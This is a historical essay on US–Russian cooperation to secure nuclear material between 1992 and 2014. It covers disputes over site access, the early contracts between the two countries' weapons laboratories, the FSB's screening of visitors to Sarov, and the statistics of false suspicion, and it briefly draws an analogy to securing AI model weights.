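# Espionage suspicions and access disputes in US–Russian nuclear security cooperation, and what they predict for AI labs

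## American aid for Russian nuclear security and the problem of access

From 1992 to 2014 the United States paid for better security at Russian nuclear sites and sent specialists to help design it. It wanted to keep nuclear warheads, and the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in them, from reaching terrorists or other governments. The two countries had until recently been enemies, and some of the sites had been too secret to appear on Soviet maps. American officials wanted to enter the buildings and see what their money had bought. Russian security officers suspected that the visits were cover for spying. The two sides argued over who could enter which buildings for most of the program.

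### What the Soviet collapse did to nuclear security

When the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, it reportedly had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (2003). The National Academies, citing US government estimates, put Russia's stock of nuclear material at about 150 metric tons of plutonium and 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium (uranium that is more than 20 percent uranium-235). About half of each was inside weapons. The rest was held at many institutes and factories as metal, oxide, solution and scrap. A bomb can be made with as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and one or two people could carry that much in ordinary containers without much danger from radiation.

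Soviet security had relied mainly on controlling people. The most important sites were in closed cities, fenced towns that outsiders could enter only with permission. Residents could not leave freely either, though they lived better than most Soviet citizens, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how the KGB screened and watched the staff. Two employees and someone from the security services had to be present whenever anyone handled material, and the penalties for breaking the rules were severe.

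Record-keeping was much weaker. Factories counted material to show they had met production quotas, and used standard estimates for material stuck in the pipes instead of measuring it. American laboratory officials told the auditors that some plant managers may have kept material off the books to cover future shortfalls.

Soviet nuclear security depended on closed borders, a feared police and workers with something to lose. By the mid-1990s, all three had weakened. An official at one major weapons facility told GAO that its workers had gone months without pay and that unvetted businesspeople were now visiting the closed city. He said thieves had taken platinum and gold from the facility, but no nuclear material. At an institute in Obninsk, staff were still counting 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel disks of uranium and plutonium. Officials in Kazakhstan came across enough highly enriched uranium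 for more than two dozen weapons, left over from a naval reactor project that the Soviet Union had dropped years before. American officials worried more about nuclear material outside weapons than about the warheads in military hands, which they thought were relatively well guarded.

### The Nunn-Lugar law and the agencies that carried it out

Congress responded by attaching an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. That law began the Nunn-Lugar program, also called Cooperative Threat Reduction. It let the President move up to $400 million out of the defense budget to destroy Soviet weapons, transport and guard them on the way to destruction, and set up "verifiable safeguards" against their spread. Recipients had to commit to helping the United States verify the destruction. The work was to use American technology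 and technicians as far as feasible.

The Senate passed the amendment by 86 votes to 8, but objections to it persisted. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* describes how supporters called the money a defense expense, while critics called it foreign aid. Some critics added that it would free Moscow to spend its own funds on new weapons. Officials who had to answer that charge every year needed proof of where the money went, which is one reason the United States later insisted on entering Russian buildings.

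The Department of Defense was in charge at first and could reimburse other agencies for their help. The aid started slowly. In July 1992, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* found that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects. According to Talmadge's *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 history of the cooperation that draws on interviews with participants, only about $10 million of that money went to securing nuclear material.

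The Defense Department and the Department of Energy (DOE) then divided the work. The Defense Department worked with the Russian Ministry of Defense on warheads in storage and in transit. DOE, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, took over management and funding of the work on plutonium and uranium in fiscal year 1996. The two departments' work began to overlap after 1998, when the Russian Navy asked DOE to help protect warheads too. By September 2002 the departments had committed $1.8 billion to security at Russian weapons sites, nearly all of it for nuclear warheads and material, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

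DOE's main counterpart was Minatom, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. Minatom ran the nuclear weapons complex, whose ten closed cities included two weapons design laboratories and the four plants where workers assembled and dismantled warheads. It also ran some of the civilian sites. The state corporation Rosatom later took over its functions.

The Federal Security Service, or FSB, is the domestic successor to the KGB. It handled counterintelligence at nuclear sites, detecting and disrupting foreign spying, so its officers had a say in which foreigners entered and what they saw.

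Americans approached these institutions along two tracks. On the government-to-government track, ministries and diplomats negotiated formal agreements before technicians started work, and these gave American officials audit and examination rights. On the lab-to-lab track, which DOE extended to material security in April 1994, American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian ones. Both governments had to approve, but the laboratories were not bound by the formal agreements and could buy Russian equipment. Talmadge credits this track with reaching the more sensitive sites in the mid-1990s. She also reports that Russian scientists brought FSB representatives into the early talks, which made a later veto less likely.

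### Protection, control and accounting

DOE officially called its work on plutonium and uranium Material Protection, Control, and Accounting (MPC&A). The three parts overlap and together address both break-ins by outsiders and theft by employees.

Protection keeps people away from the material and stops them from carrying it out. It includes fences with sensors and cameras, armed guards, strong doors, and monitors at the exits that detect radiation from anything a person or vehicle is removing. Control keeps track of who has custody. Staff store material in containers with tamper-indicating seals, a badge system limits who may enter, and at least two authorized people must be present when anyone opens a container. Accounting is the bookkeeping, and its central tool is the material balance. At regular intervals the staff measure what is in an area and compare the result with the records:

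inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If nothing is missing and every measurement is perfect, the difference is zero. Real measurements have errors, so analysts check whether the difference is larger than error alone would explain. They also look for a trend over many periods, since an employee might steal a little at a time.

DOE installed all this in two phases. Rapid upgrades bricked up windows, installed better doors and locks, and added seals and the two-person rule, all at low cost. Comprehensive upgrades added electronic sensors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerized accounts. DOE's guidelines said that material that was easier to turn into a weapon should get more protection. They also said that equipment should sit close to the material, around vaults and work areas, because a thief can more easily bypass a barrier at the edge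 of the site.

### The access problem

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) lists four reasons DOE officials gave for needing physical access: to confirm what kind of material a building held, to design a suitable security system, to make sure that workers had installed the equipment properly, and to make sure that the site ran it properly and for its intended purpose. The first two require access before the work and the last two after it, so one visit is not enough. In between, American and Russian specialists carried out a vulnerability assessment, which estimated how likely the existing defenses were to stop a theft and therefore described the building's weak points.

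The auditors found many cases where a lack of checking had caused problems. At Tomsk-7, a large plutonium site, the American team had not verified what it was protecting and put equipment around material that posed little risk. DOE spent about $1 million on a building in the closed city of Snezhinsk that no DOE team had ever been allowed to enter. Where auditors could walk around, they found problems that invoices would not have revealed. One site had received heavy metal containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some stood empty while the material was kept in older, weaker ones. Another site left the gate of its central storage facility open and unattended during the day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. Three of the nine sites that GAO visited for the 2001 report had problems of this sort.

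From the host's side, the same visit teaches a foreign specialist the floor plan, the guards' routine, the amount and form of the material, and the weakest wall. A counterintelligence officer would recognize this as a target list. Even an honest engineer would worry the officer, because the engineer also writes a trip report that goes into a foreign government's files. Minatom cited national security and Russia's laws on state secrets when it turned teams away. Roth (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, writes that the FSB disliked the level of access Americans received because it feared they would use the visits to gather intelligence.

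Access also depended on reciprocity. According to Talmadge, the Russians kept Americans out of any area of Mayak, a plutonium complex in the Urals, if Russians had been unable to enter the equivalent area of Hanford, the comparable American site.

Russia refused access more often where the work was more secret. In February 2001, DOE teams could not enter 104 of the 252 Russian buildings that DOE had listed as needing better security.

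| Type of site | Buildings needing upgrades | Closed to American teams |
|---|---|---|
| Naval fuel | 36 | 0 |
| Civilian | 89 | 11 (12%) |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 127 | 93 (73%) |

Two years later the share in the weapons complex was 74 percent, although that was where most of the material lay.

### One storage building

Suppose a building in a closed city holds plutonium in sealed cans, and the United States pays for a fence with sensors, a sensor on the vault door and a computerized accounting system. (The quantities here are invented.)

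A fence does little by itself. After it triggers an alarm, the remaining barriers have to hold the thief for longer than the guards need to arrive. If the doors and locks would take six minutes to break and the guards arrive in four, the fence has done its job with two minutes to spare. To confirm this, the checker sets off the alarm, times the guards and learns how strong the inner doors are. Walking along the fence also shows the checker which areas the cameras miss. An attacker planning a raid would want the same information, especially the two-minute margin.

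The Russian Ministry of Defense once told the Pentagon that it needed 123 kilometers of fencing for warhead storage sites at 52 locations, but it would not say where the sites were. GAO reported that American planners still used the figures to estimate how much security work the sites needed in all.

Checking the door sensor requires going inside, or at least up to the vault. The checker opens the door, confirms that the signal reaches the alarm station and watches how the guards respond. In doing so, the checker learns how thick the door is, where the cable runs, when the door is normally open and who has permission to open it. A foreign intelligence service could use those names to find employees to recruit. At one site GAO visited, its team set off metal detectors and the guards did not react. The team also saw exposed alarm cables that an intruder could easily have cut. A project manager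 needs to know about such weaknesses to fix them, but an intruder could use the same information until they are fixed.

Suppose a plant's accounting records show 1,000 kilograms of plutonium at the start of a period, 50 received and 40 shipped. The vault should hold 1,010 kilograms, but the staff measure 1,009.4, an inventory difference of 0.6 kilograms. If the measurements are accurate only to within a kilogram, the difference does not show whether any plutonium is missing. A checker who confirms the calculation learns how much plutonium the building holds, in what form, and how fast it moves. At a warhead plant, the flow would indicate how many weapons Russia was building or taking apart, and the mass and composition of a component can give clues to the weapon's design. The checker also learns that a theft of half a kilogram would probably go unnoticed. Sixteen such thefts would add up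 to the eight kilograms needed for a bomb, so the trend over many periods matters.

Closer to the center of a nuclear site, the secrets are more sensitive and security equipment is more useful against dishonest employees. Some Russian sites showed visitors only the perimeter, which protected their most sensitive information but meant that the aid helped mainly against outsiders. A senior member of the Russian Ministry of Defense said in 1999 that the greatest threat to warhead security came from insider knowledge of security systems and procedures. That remark supports both sides of the access dispute, since it is a reason to install the inner layers of security and to be careful about who learns how they work. American and Russian scientists tried to get around the problem by replacing visits with assurances such as photographs, videotape and signed certificates.

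### Outline, 1991–2014

- **December 1991:** The Nunn-Lugar law takes effect.
- **1992:** Directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories exchange visits, and two laboratories sign a first contract, for scientific experiments.
- **September 1993:** The Pentagon and Minatom agree on a first security upgrade, at a fuel line whose uranium is unsuitable for weapons.
- **April 1994:** DOE opens the lab-to-lab track to material security.
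- **January 1995:** Minatom agrees to admit Americans to five facilities with weapons-usable material.
- **Fiscal year 1996:** DOE takes over the material security program from the Pentagon.
- **September 1999:** DOE suspends new work at the two weapons design laboratories and the four warhead plants for lack of access.
- **September 2001:** DOE and Minatom sign an access agreement, which opens few new buildings.
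- **February 2003:** The Pentagon and the Russian Ministry of Defense sign an access agreement for warhead storage sites.
- **2005:** Presidents Bush and Putin agree at Bratislava to speed up the work, and Roth calls what followed arguably its most successful period.
- **2013:** The original Nunn-Lugar agreement expires, and Russia leaves its Ministry of Defense out of the replacement.
- **December 2014:** Russia tells the United States that it is ending American-funded security upgrades at its nuclear sites.

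The record is now relevant to AI labs because a state that helped a rival guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would likewise have to learn how someone could steal them.

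## The first contracts between American and Russian weapons laboratories, 1992–1996

Until January 1995, the closest American diplomats could get to Russian bomb material was a factory line making reactor fuel that was not enriched enough for a bomb. By then, American weapons scientists had carried out explosive experiments with Russian colleagues at Arzamas-16 (now Sarov), the closed city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. The Americans had also signed contracts to work on nuclear security there.

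Most of the evidence about how this happened comes from people who took part. The fullest early account is Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of eleven staff members from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first American atomic bombs. No Russian took part, and Siegfried Hecker, the laboratory's director, ended the discussion by saying he would like to hear the Russian version. Talmadge takes many of her quotations about the early years from the same round table, so the two accounts are not independent. The main outside check comes from GAO, whose auditors toured several sites and interviewed Russian officials.

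### Weapons scientists before 1992

Some of the scientists had been reading each other's papers for decades. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 both used explosives to compress magnetic fields to extreme strengths. Fowler first came across Pavlovskii's work in 1965, but Soviet authorities kept Pavlovskii away from the early conferences, and the two did not meet until 1982. They became friends, though Fowler recalled that each was also trying to get information out of the other. In the early 1980s the US Air Force had Los Alamos copy one of Pavlovskii's generators at a cost of almost $300,000, and Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans had not ordered one from him.

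Larger groups met in 1988 through the Joint Verification Experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but each side accused the other of cheating and the US Senate had not ratified it. The two governments therefore sent their weapons scientists to measure one explosion at each other's test site. The teams lowered cables into a hole beside the bomb, and the speed of the shock wave along a cable showed how powerful the explosion was. A cable that close to a bomb can also pick up secrets about its design, so the scientists faced an early version of the access problem. In the negotiations that followed, American and Soviet scientists worked together on devices to keep classified information out of the cables.

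Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, led the Soviet technical team. He told an American colleague that he had once sat on a committee that picked American cities as targets, and that the job would be harder now that he could put faces to them. According to Hecker (2017), Mikhailov thought the main result of the experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. In October 1990 he invited an American delegation to Arzamas-16. He said he had needed two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy to arrange the visit, and he did not ask for a return visit.

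Washington responded slowly. Hecker told the round table that the Americans took a long time to get out of "the intelligence mode". They suspected the Soviet scientists only wanted secrets, and were themselves very curious about a weapons program they knew little about.

### The directors' exchange and the first science contract

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked the heads of his laboratories how to keep Soviet bomb designers from selling their skills abroad. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Russian institutes. Two months later, the directors of Russia's two weapons design laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk), visited their American counterparts, Los Alamos and Livermore. Hecker remembered those meetings as formal and even suspicious.

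The American directors made their return visit later in February 1992. On the first morning at Arzamas-16, a guard limited Hecker's run to the edge of a soccer field. Hecker complained to Vladimir Belugin, the Russian director, and could then run through the town.

At Chelyabinsk-70 the two delegations drew up a list of joint projects that included the security of warheads and nuclear material. Hecker writes that, from what he heard, the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the President, declared that the list did not exist and threw it away. Watkins approved only the basic science. Everything else had to go through the slower government process set up for the Nunn-Lugar program.

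The laboratories therefore began with physics. Pavlovskii handed Steve Younger, a Los Alamos program manager, an 11-page list of topics, and Younger crossed out large parts of it as sensitive or classified. When Younger came to Arzamas-16 in June 1992, Belugin told him that the Americans kept making promises and delivering nothing, and that this would be his last visit unless something came of it. By the end of the week, the two sides had agreed on two experiments.

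The contracts followed in October. Los Alamos would pay $100,000 for a test of a large Russian generator at Arzamas-16, and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, to be used at Los Alamos. DOE allowed the work but did not fund it, so the laboratory paid from its own research budget. It paid only on delivery and did not try to track how the Russians spent the money, which avoided the audits that slowed the government track. This was possible only because Los Alamos could see for itself the results it was buying, which is harder when the purchase is a secure vault.

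The scientists still worked under close guard. In August 1993 the Russians showed the American team the generator in one of the most tightly guarded areas of Arzamas-16. Younger recalled a ring of large technicians who bumped into any American who strayed outside it. The experiment took place the next month, and in October eight Russians came to Los Alamos for the first joint experiments inside its security fence. In January 1994 Hecker and Belugin signed an umbrella contract that capped spending at $2 million and settled the legal terms in advance, so the laboratories could start a new project with a task order as short as two pages.

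### Elektrostal and the government track

The Defense Department had begun negotiating with Minatom over the security of nuclear material in early 1992. Talmadge quotes a senior American official as saying that the two governments had about one significant exchange every few months, because committees from several agencies had to prepare each message. The Defense Department held the money, DOE managed the work and the State Department cleared the travel. Once all three had agreed on a position, they saw any change to it as a concession to Russia.

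In September 1993 the Defense Department and Minatom agreed on a model security upgrade at Elektrostal, a civilian fuel factory. The upgrade covered a line that made low-enriched uranium fuel, but not the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium also held there.

American negotiators had hoped to move on from the low-enriched uranium line to the highly enriched one. In March 1994 they proposed projects at two plants that made highly enriched fuel. Minatom refused, according to GAO, saying that bomb-usable material was a sensitive subject and that the two sides needed experience with low-enriched uranium first. That summer the Russians also turned down an American offer of quick, simple upgrades at important sites. In January 1995 Minatom agreed to admit Americans to five facilities, including the highly enriched line at Elektrostal. The two lines turned out to be in the same building,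 so equipment installed for the low-enriched line also protected the highly enriched one.

Other problems besides secrecy delayed the work. Minatom was fighting with Russia's nuclear regulator over authority, and Russian officials did not want to admit formally that their controls were weak. The American rule favoring American goods caused further delays. Ron Augustson of Los Alamos, who spent 1992 and 1993 on plans for a storage facility for material from dismantled warheads, said there was no money to pay Russian workers or buy Russian materials.

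By the end of fiscal year 1995, the government track had committed $27.5 million to material security in Russia and spent $2 million of it. The laboratory track had committed $17.1 million and spent $14.3 million in two years. GAO warned that the Defense Department's spending figures could greatly understate the work done. Defense officials objected to how a draft of the GAO report compared the two tracks' success. They said the tracks complemented each other, and GAO changed the text.

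### The June 1994 contracts

Since early 1993, Hecker had been pressing DOE to let the laboratories work on material security. In April 1994, he met Charles Curtis, the department's new under secretary. The day before, members of Congress had criticized Curtis over reports of stolen Russian nuclear material and over the government track's lack of progress. Curtis told Hecker to go ahead and promised to find about $2 million.

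Younger phoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, and asked whether a joint program was possible. Il'kaev needed Moscow's approval and got it after one weekend of calls. Six weeks later, in June 1994, Hecker signed six contracts at Arzamas-16. He also signed contracts with Chelyabinsk-70 and with the Kurchatov Institute, a civilian research center in Moscow that later helped bring the Russian Navy into the cooperation.

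They could move this fast partly because of the government track. Augustson and a colleague had met Il'kaev and two other Arzamas-16 scientists in 1992 through the stalled storage project. They had spent almost two years discussing how a modern accounting system would work, and had once sketched one on a paper napkin. When Curtis gave his approval, the people who would write the plan already knew each other and what they wanted to build.

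The Russians took about as long to admit that they needed it. In February 1992 Hecker had asked his hosts how they would find out within a few hours whether all their plutonium was there, and got no answer. During the June 1994 visit, as he and Belugin drove out through the double fence around Arzamas-16, Hecker asked how Belugin knew that nobody was leaving with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen because the punishment would be so severe, but when Hecker kept asking, he finally said, "It's a problem."

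### Building 116 and the nine sites

Work at Arzamas-16 began within two months. The scientists built a demonstration system to show other Russian sites, with computerized accounts, instruments that measured material inside containers, access controls, and a storage area with cameras, seals and motion detectors. GAO's auditors, who saw it running in March 1995, reported that it had no direct or immediate effect on the protection of bomb material.

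The first real stock of nuclear material to get better protection was at the Kurchatov Institute. Building 116 held highly enriched uranium in the middle of Moscow, and for several years after the Cold War only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman protected it. By the end of 1994 the scientists had largely finished a new security system. Talmadge puts the cost of the laboratories' security work up to that point at less than $2 million, which fits GAO's figure of $1.6 million spent in fiscal year 1994.

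GAO describes what appears to be the Building 116 project, though it doesn't name the building, at a Kurchatov reactor site with about 80 kilograms of bomb-usable material, enough for three bombs. The site had a new fence with sensors and cameras, a metal detector, a radiation monitor at the entrance and computerized accounts. Elsewhere in the institute, the auditors walked into a building with several hundred kilograms of material without showing identification. That building had one unarmed guard and no fence of its own.

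These early results are weaker evidence of Minatom's openness than they seem. The Arzamas-16 demonstration protected no actual stock, and the Kurchatov Institute did not belong to Minatom. In 1994 the ministry had let the scientists into a weapons laboratory to build a model, but it had not yet given them access to its own bomb material, which it was refusing the diplomats too. Work on real stocks at Minatom sites followed in 1995, when the ministry was also opening up to the government track.

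The finished projects helped persuade others. Nuclear experts from all over Russia came to see the Kurchatov system in February 1995. Mikhailov later moved the exhibits to his office and showed them to hundreds of officials. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on Russia at the National Security Council, told Talmadge that Minatom began approaching the Americans after seeing the Kurchatov demonstration. The February event came too late to explain Minatom's agreement in January, although top American officials had toured the building in December during a meeting of the two governments.

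By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine sites. Talmadge rated these sites, along with 17 where the government track had started work by 1997, on how much bomb-usable material they held and how sensitive their activities were.

| Talmadge's rating | Laboratory track (9 sites) | Government track (17 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| High for nuclear material | 5 | 1 |
| High for sensitivity | 3 | 1 |
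| Low for both | 0 | 9 |

The gap is partly due to a division of labor, since the government track dealt mainly with civilian sites. "Under way" could also mean anything from a few radiation monitors at a gate to a full system. Russian law closed the most sensitive buildings to foreigners, and the laboratories were still working out how to accept assurances instead of visits there.

### What lowered suspicion

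The participants put personal trust first. In their best-known story, Belugin paused with his pen in hand before signing the June 1994 contracts and looked at Hecker. Younger said you could see Belugin thinking, "I'm taking a hell of a risk here." Belugin's actions are better evidence than Younger's guess at his thoughts. He signed a document acknowledging a weakness in Russian security, in a country where people remembered what had happened to those who spoke too freely during earlier thaws.

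Hecker makes the general case in *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume book he edited in 2016, with articles by dozens of American and Russian participants. In *Nuclear cooperation essential*, he traces the title to Lev Ryabev, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, who said that the two countries had entered the nuclear century in one boat and that their scientists were doomed to work together. In *Epilogue*, the book's closing chapter, Hecker argues that starting with joint science made it possible to discuss security. Scientists are used to showing each other their results and having them criticized, and by doing this with harmless physics, each side learned that the other was competent and loyal to its own country.

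He adds that neither side's secrets suffered. A participant would have trouble knowing that, because he cannot see what the other side's intelligence service learned. At the Los Alamos round table, Hugh Casey, who ran industrial projects with former Soviet institutes, said the Russian exchanges were the only foreign ones he had known that brought more technical information into the United States than they sent out. He was defending the program's cost, but a Russian security officer could have taken his remark as a reason to end the visits.

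The book includes Russian testimony, but that testimony has limits. Russian colleagues were going to edit the book with Hecker but withdrew in 2014, after Russia's invasion of Crimea. In *Doomed to Cooperate*, an interview for a Los Alamos magazine (Phippen 2020), Hecker said they let him use their articles because these had already cleared classification review. The articles are therefore unlikely to contain much that a security service would have wanted left out.

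About half the equipment in the Arzamas-16 demonstration was Russian, and GAO's auditors saw equipment from both countries in use. Using Russian equipment gave Russian institutes paid work and probably also reassured security officers, who had reason to worry about what might be hidden inside a foreign camera or computer. Augustson said that the Russians were preparing to make their own equipment for the most sensitive locations.

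The two sides also designed the systems together and wrote the plan in both languages, so Russian scientists could present it in Moscow as their own work. Hecker called the method "you work your government, we'll work our government". The scientists settled the details among themselves, and each group then took the plan to its own officials. This made the plan harder for a Minatom official to reject, because it came from his own experts. Rejecting an American proposal on the government track would have been easier and might even have helped him at home.

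The Russians had their own reasons for working with the American laboratories. Hecker writes that the American government saw Russia's nuclear complex as an "inheritance from hell", while the Russian government hoped to rebuild its industry on it. Diplomats who came to talk about theft were asking Russia to admit a failing, while the American physicists offered recognition as equals. Pavlovskii said that his institute did not want welfare. The Russians also thought that being seen to work with Los Alamos would improve their standing with their own government, and they preferred working with their old rival to working with a larger group of countries. In 1992 Belugin was very negative about an international science center backed by the United States, Europe and Japan, and the Russians explained that they did not want to share sensitive matters with so many countries.

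Mikhailov protected the cooperation politically. He called himself a hawk and was close to President Boris Yeltsin, so it was hard to accuse him of being soft on the Americans. Talmadge writes that he often convinced the security services that the cooperation served Russia. He also had practical reasons to back it. About a million people worked in his ministry's complex, and an American who had negotiated with him said that Mikhailov felt personally responsible for supporting them. The arrangement depended heavily on him, and the FSB tightened its control sharply after he resigned in 1998.

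The evidence about the FSB is the weakest. Talmadge says that Russian scientists brought FSB representatives into the early talks, but her only source is an e-mail Hecker sent her in 2004 about what the Russians had done on their own side ten years earlier. Her claim is plausible. Younger mentioned that no security people were present when Belugin spoke to him privately in August 1993, which suggests that they usually were. But even if FSB officers did attend the talks, they may have been there to help shape the project or only to watch the foreigners.

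### Whether a weak state opened the doors

A skeptic would say that trust had little to do with it. In the early 1990s the Russian state could not pay its scientists or control its ministries, so foreigners with dollars could enter places that a working government would have kept closed. The participants' accounts support this. Younger met scientists who struggled to buy insulin for their children. In the private conversation of August 1993, Belugin told him that the institute was getting desperate and would have to "do something else" if America did not help. Talmadge, who gives the scientists most of the credit, also writes that Mikhailov could approve the early work because the state above him was weak.

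The first invitations came before the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet scientists proposed joint research in 1988, and in 1990 Mikhailov brought Americans to Arzamas-16 with permission from near the top of the Soviet government. Joseph Pilat, the most skeptical member of the Los Alamos round table, warned against reading too much into these early contacts. He thought Soviet scientists were still working within or at the margins of a limited government agenda, and that the real change came only with the failed coup of August 1991 and the collapse that followed.

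Russia was also just as weak when it dealt with the diplomats, so weakness alone cannot explain why the laboratories got a better answer. The same ministry under the same minister rejected the diplomats' request in March 1994 and approved the laboratories' plan a few weeks later, after one weekend. Trust might explain the difference, but so might money, because the laboratories could pay Russians directly and the government track mostly could not. The laboratories also asked for less, since a demonstration without bomb material revealed fewer secrets than a visit to a fuel plant. Nobody tested the effects of trust, money and the smaller request separately.

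Most likely, the state's weakness left the decision to a few people, and the scientists' shared history, modest request and cash were enough to persuade them. A strong state might still approve such a plan, but more officials would have to agree, and its security service would be harder to get around. This seriously limits the case's use as a model for the United States and China. Even in Russia the opening was short, and by late 1995 the FSB had begun to impose formal controls on what individual nuclear sites could negotiate on their own.

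## The Federal Security Service and visitors to the closed city of Sarov

In December 2001 a local newspaper in Sarov published remarks by Nikolay Zelenkin, deputy head of the FSB's office in the city. Zelenkin said that foreign intelligence services had stepped up their efforts against Sarov's nuclear facilities. Over the previous three or four years, he said, DOE and its main laboratories had hired many people who called themselves retired military officers and worked in security, administration or management. "Obviously, this is a cover," he said, claiming that they worked for the intelligence services. The FSB had therefore become stricter about visits to the weapons institute and to Avangard, the city's warhead plant. That year its officers in Moscow and Sarov had turned away about ten delegations, mostly from American laboratories.

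Bukharin, a researcher at Princeton, quotes these remarks at length in *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership* (2003). He warns that the FSB publishes very little about itself, so any outside account of it is partly guesswork.

Zelenkin also complained that the visitors wanted "any information", even about the city's economy and social conditions, and that foreign services were trying to dismantle Russia's nuclear complex. Both complaints had some basis in what the Americans were openly doing. In 1998 DOE had started the Nuclear Cities Initiative to convert weapons facilities to civilian work and find other jobs for weapons scientists. Toevs (2023), who worked on it for Los Alamos, recalls asking people in Sarov to rate their morale from 1 to 10. They answered minus 5. Congress wanted to know how many nuclear secrets the new jobs had kept from countries like Iran. Toevs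 says this was impossible to measure because he would have had to know how many scientists had left weapons work. An FSB officer reading these questions would have seen foreigners asking about the morale of weapons scientists and the number who had left.

The FSB could watch visitors closely because Sarov was hard to enter. Americans came by overnight train from Moscow, in cars that only the weapons institute could book. Security staff checked their names against a list, took their passports and drove them through three guarded fences. At the hotel, they had to hand over their laptops and any device that could transmit. According to Russian Life (2020), Russian residents had to apply to the FSB three months ahead even for a visit from close family, and could not invite friends.

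### How the FSB looked for spies

Bukharin bases his description of the FSB's method mainly on a Russian book by Iosif Legan, *KGB-FSB: Looking from the Inside*. The work began with a forecast, in which analysts used foreign intelligence, informants' reports and records of earlier visits to estimate which services were active in Russia, who their officers were and what they would go after. FSB managers used the forecast to decide where to concentrate their own officers, and later to judge the results.

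The officers then studied each visitor's career and itinerary, secretly followed some visitors, and looked for personal weaknesses. If a visitor seemed to be trying to recruit a Russian, they investigated the Russian as well. Zelenkin said that after a foreign delegation left, his office reviewed what the delegates had asked, discussed and shown interest in.

Once FSB officers suspected someone of spying, they tried to disrupt that person's activities. They might try to recruit the suspect, pass on false information or steer the suspect toward something of little value. In a closed city they could also refuse entry, without a trial and without having to show that anyone in the delegation was a spy.

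The weakness of this method is that the forecast is also the standard for judging results. If analysts predict many spies and officers find few, the officers seem to have failed. Bukharin argues that worst-case forecasts therefore pressure officers to find spies who may not exist. They might suspect that a man who keeps checking his inside pocket is operating a hidden device, or that a woman who often looks behind her is checking for surveillance.

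American visitors sometimes gave Russian security officers much better reasons for suspicion. *Reminiscenses of Russia* (Lindemuth, 2017) describes how Lindemuth and his Los Alamos colleagues began carrying unclassified US military maps of the Sarov area in January 1992 to get their bearings. Russians crowded around whenever the Americans took out the maps, and many had apparently never seen their area in such detail. In March 1993 the Americans brought satellite images of the whole town and gave them to a deputy director of the institute at a banquet.

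Lindemuth is sure that the maps made the security staff uncomfortable. The scientists laughed at the satellite images, and the institute later declassified a large relief map of the city and put it in its museum, though it did not let the Americans photograph the map. Years later, Ryabev, who oversaw the Russian weapons complex, was showing Toevs some buildings at Avangard on a map and mentioned a nearby road that Toevs would know "from looking at your satellite photos". Senior Russians could joke about American surveillance, but an officer responsible for keeping the city's secrets had less reason to.

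### The Edmond Pope case

Bukharin's most detailed example of the method comes from outside the nuclear program. In 2000 the FSB arrested Edmond Pope, an American businessman who had once worked in US naval intelligence, and accused him of trying to buy reports with secret information about the Squall, a high-speed Russian torpedo. A Russian court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and Putin then pardoned him. Bukharin's account relies mostly on FSB and other Russian material, so it is good evidence of how the FSB reasoned but is not enough to establish whether Pope was a spy.

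The FSB had already decided, with some reason, that Western governments were after the torpedo. Russia had stopped Canada from buying several Squalls from Kyrgyzstan. Pope's naval career and the institutes he visited fit the FSB's view, so officers watched him almost continuously when he was in Russia. They reported that he would step into the metro and straight out again on his way to meetings, and that he chose meeting places that were hard to watch. He bought the most controversial report informally and paid cash. The FSB also had reports that US naval intelligence let its officers pose as businesspeople, and Pope represented a small company.

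Pope had also brought a technical expert, Daniel Kiely. The FSB concluded that Kiely was there to judge the information and tell Pope what to look for next, so its investigators considered the case a textbook espionage operation.

Pope's movements, if the officers described them accurately, are hard to explain innocently. But the rest of the profile would fit many nuclear security delegations. They kept returning to sensitive institutes, some members probably had a military background, and they always brought experts, because nobody else could design the equipment. The FSB needed evidence of what visitors did once they arrived, which it could not get from delegations it had refused to admit.

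### Why most suspects would be innocent

If few visitors are spies, even good warning signs will mostly pick out innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 Americans visit and that 2 percent of them are intelligence officers. Suppose also that the FSB's warning signs flag 90 percent of the officers and 20 percent of everyone else. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Intelligence officers | Other visitors | Total |
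|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 784 | 786 |
| All visitors | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged visitor is an officer is

18 / (18 + 196) ≈ 8%

The other 92 percent are engineers, managers and interpreters who asked an awkward question or once served in the navy.

The result depends heavily on the forecast. An analyst who believes that 20 percent of visitors are officers would calculate that a flagged visitor has a 53 percent chance of being one, even though the visitor's behavior is the same. The analyst could discover the mistake, because a forecast of 20 percent implies about 340 flagged visitors and the FSB would count only 214. But officers under pressure to find spies might lower their standards for flagging visitors until the count matched the forecast.

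Refusing whole delegations makes the problem worse. If a five-person team is a random sample of these visitors, there is about a 70 percent chance that the FSB will flag at least one member, but only about a 10 percent chance that the team includes an officer. Turning away every team with a flagged member would therefore keep out most American teams.

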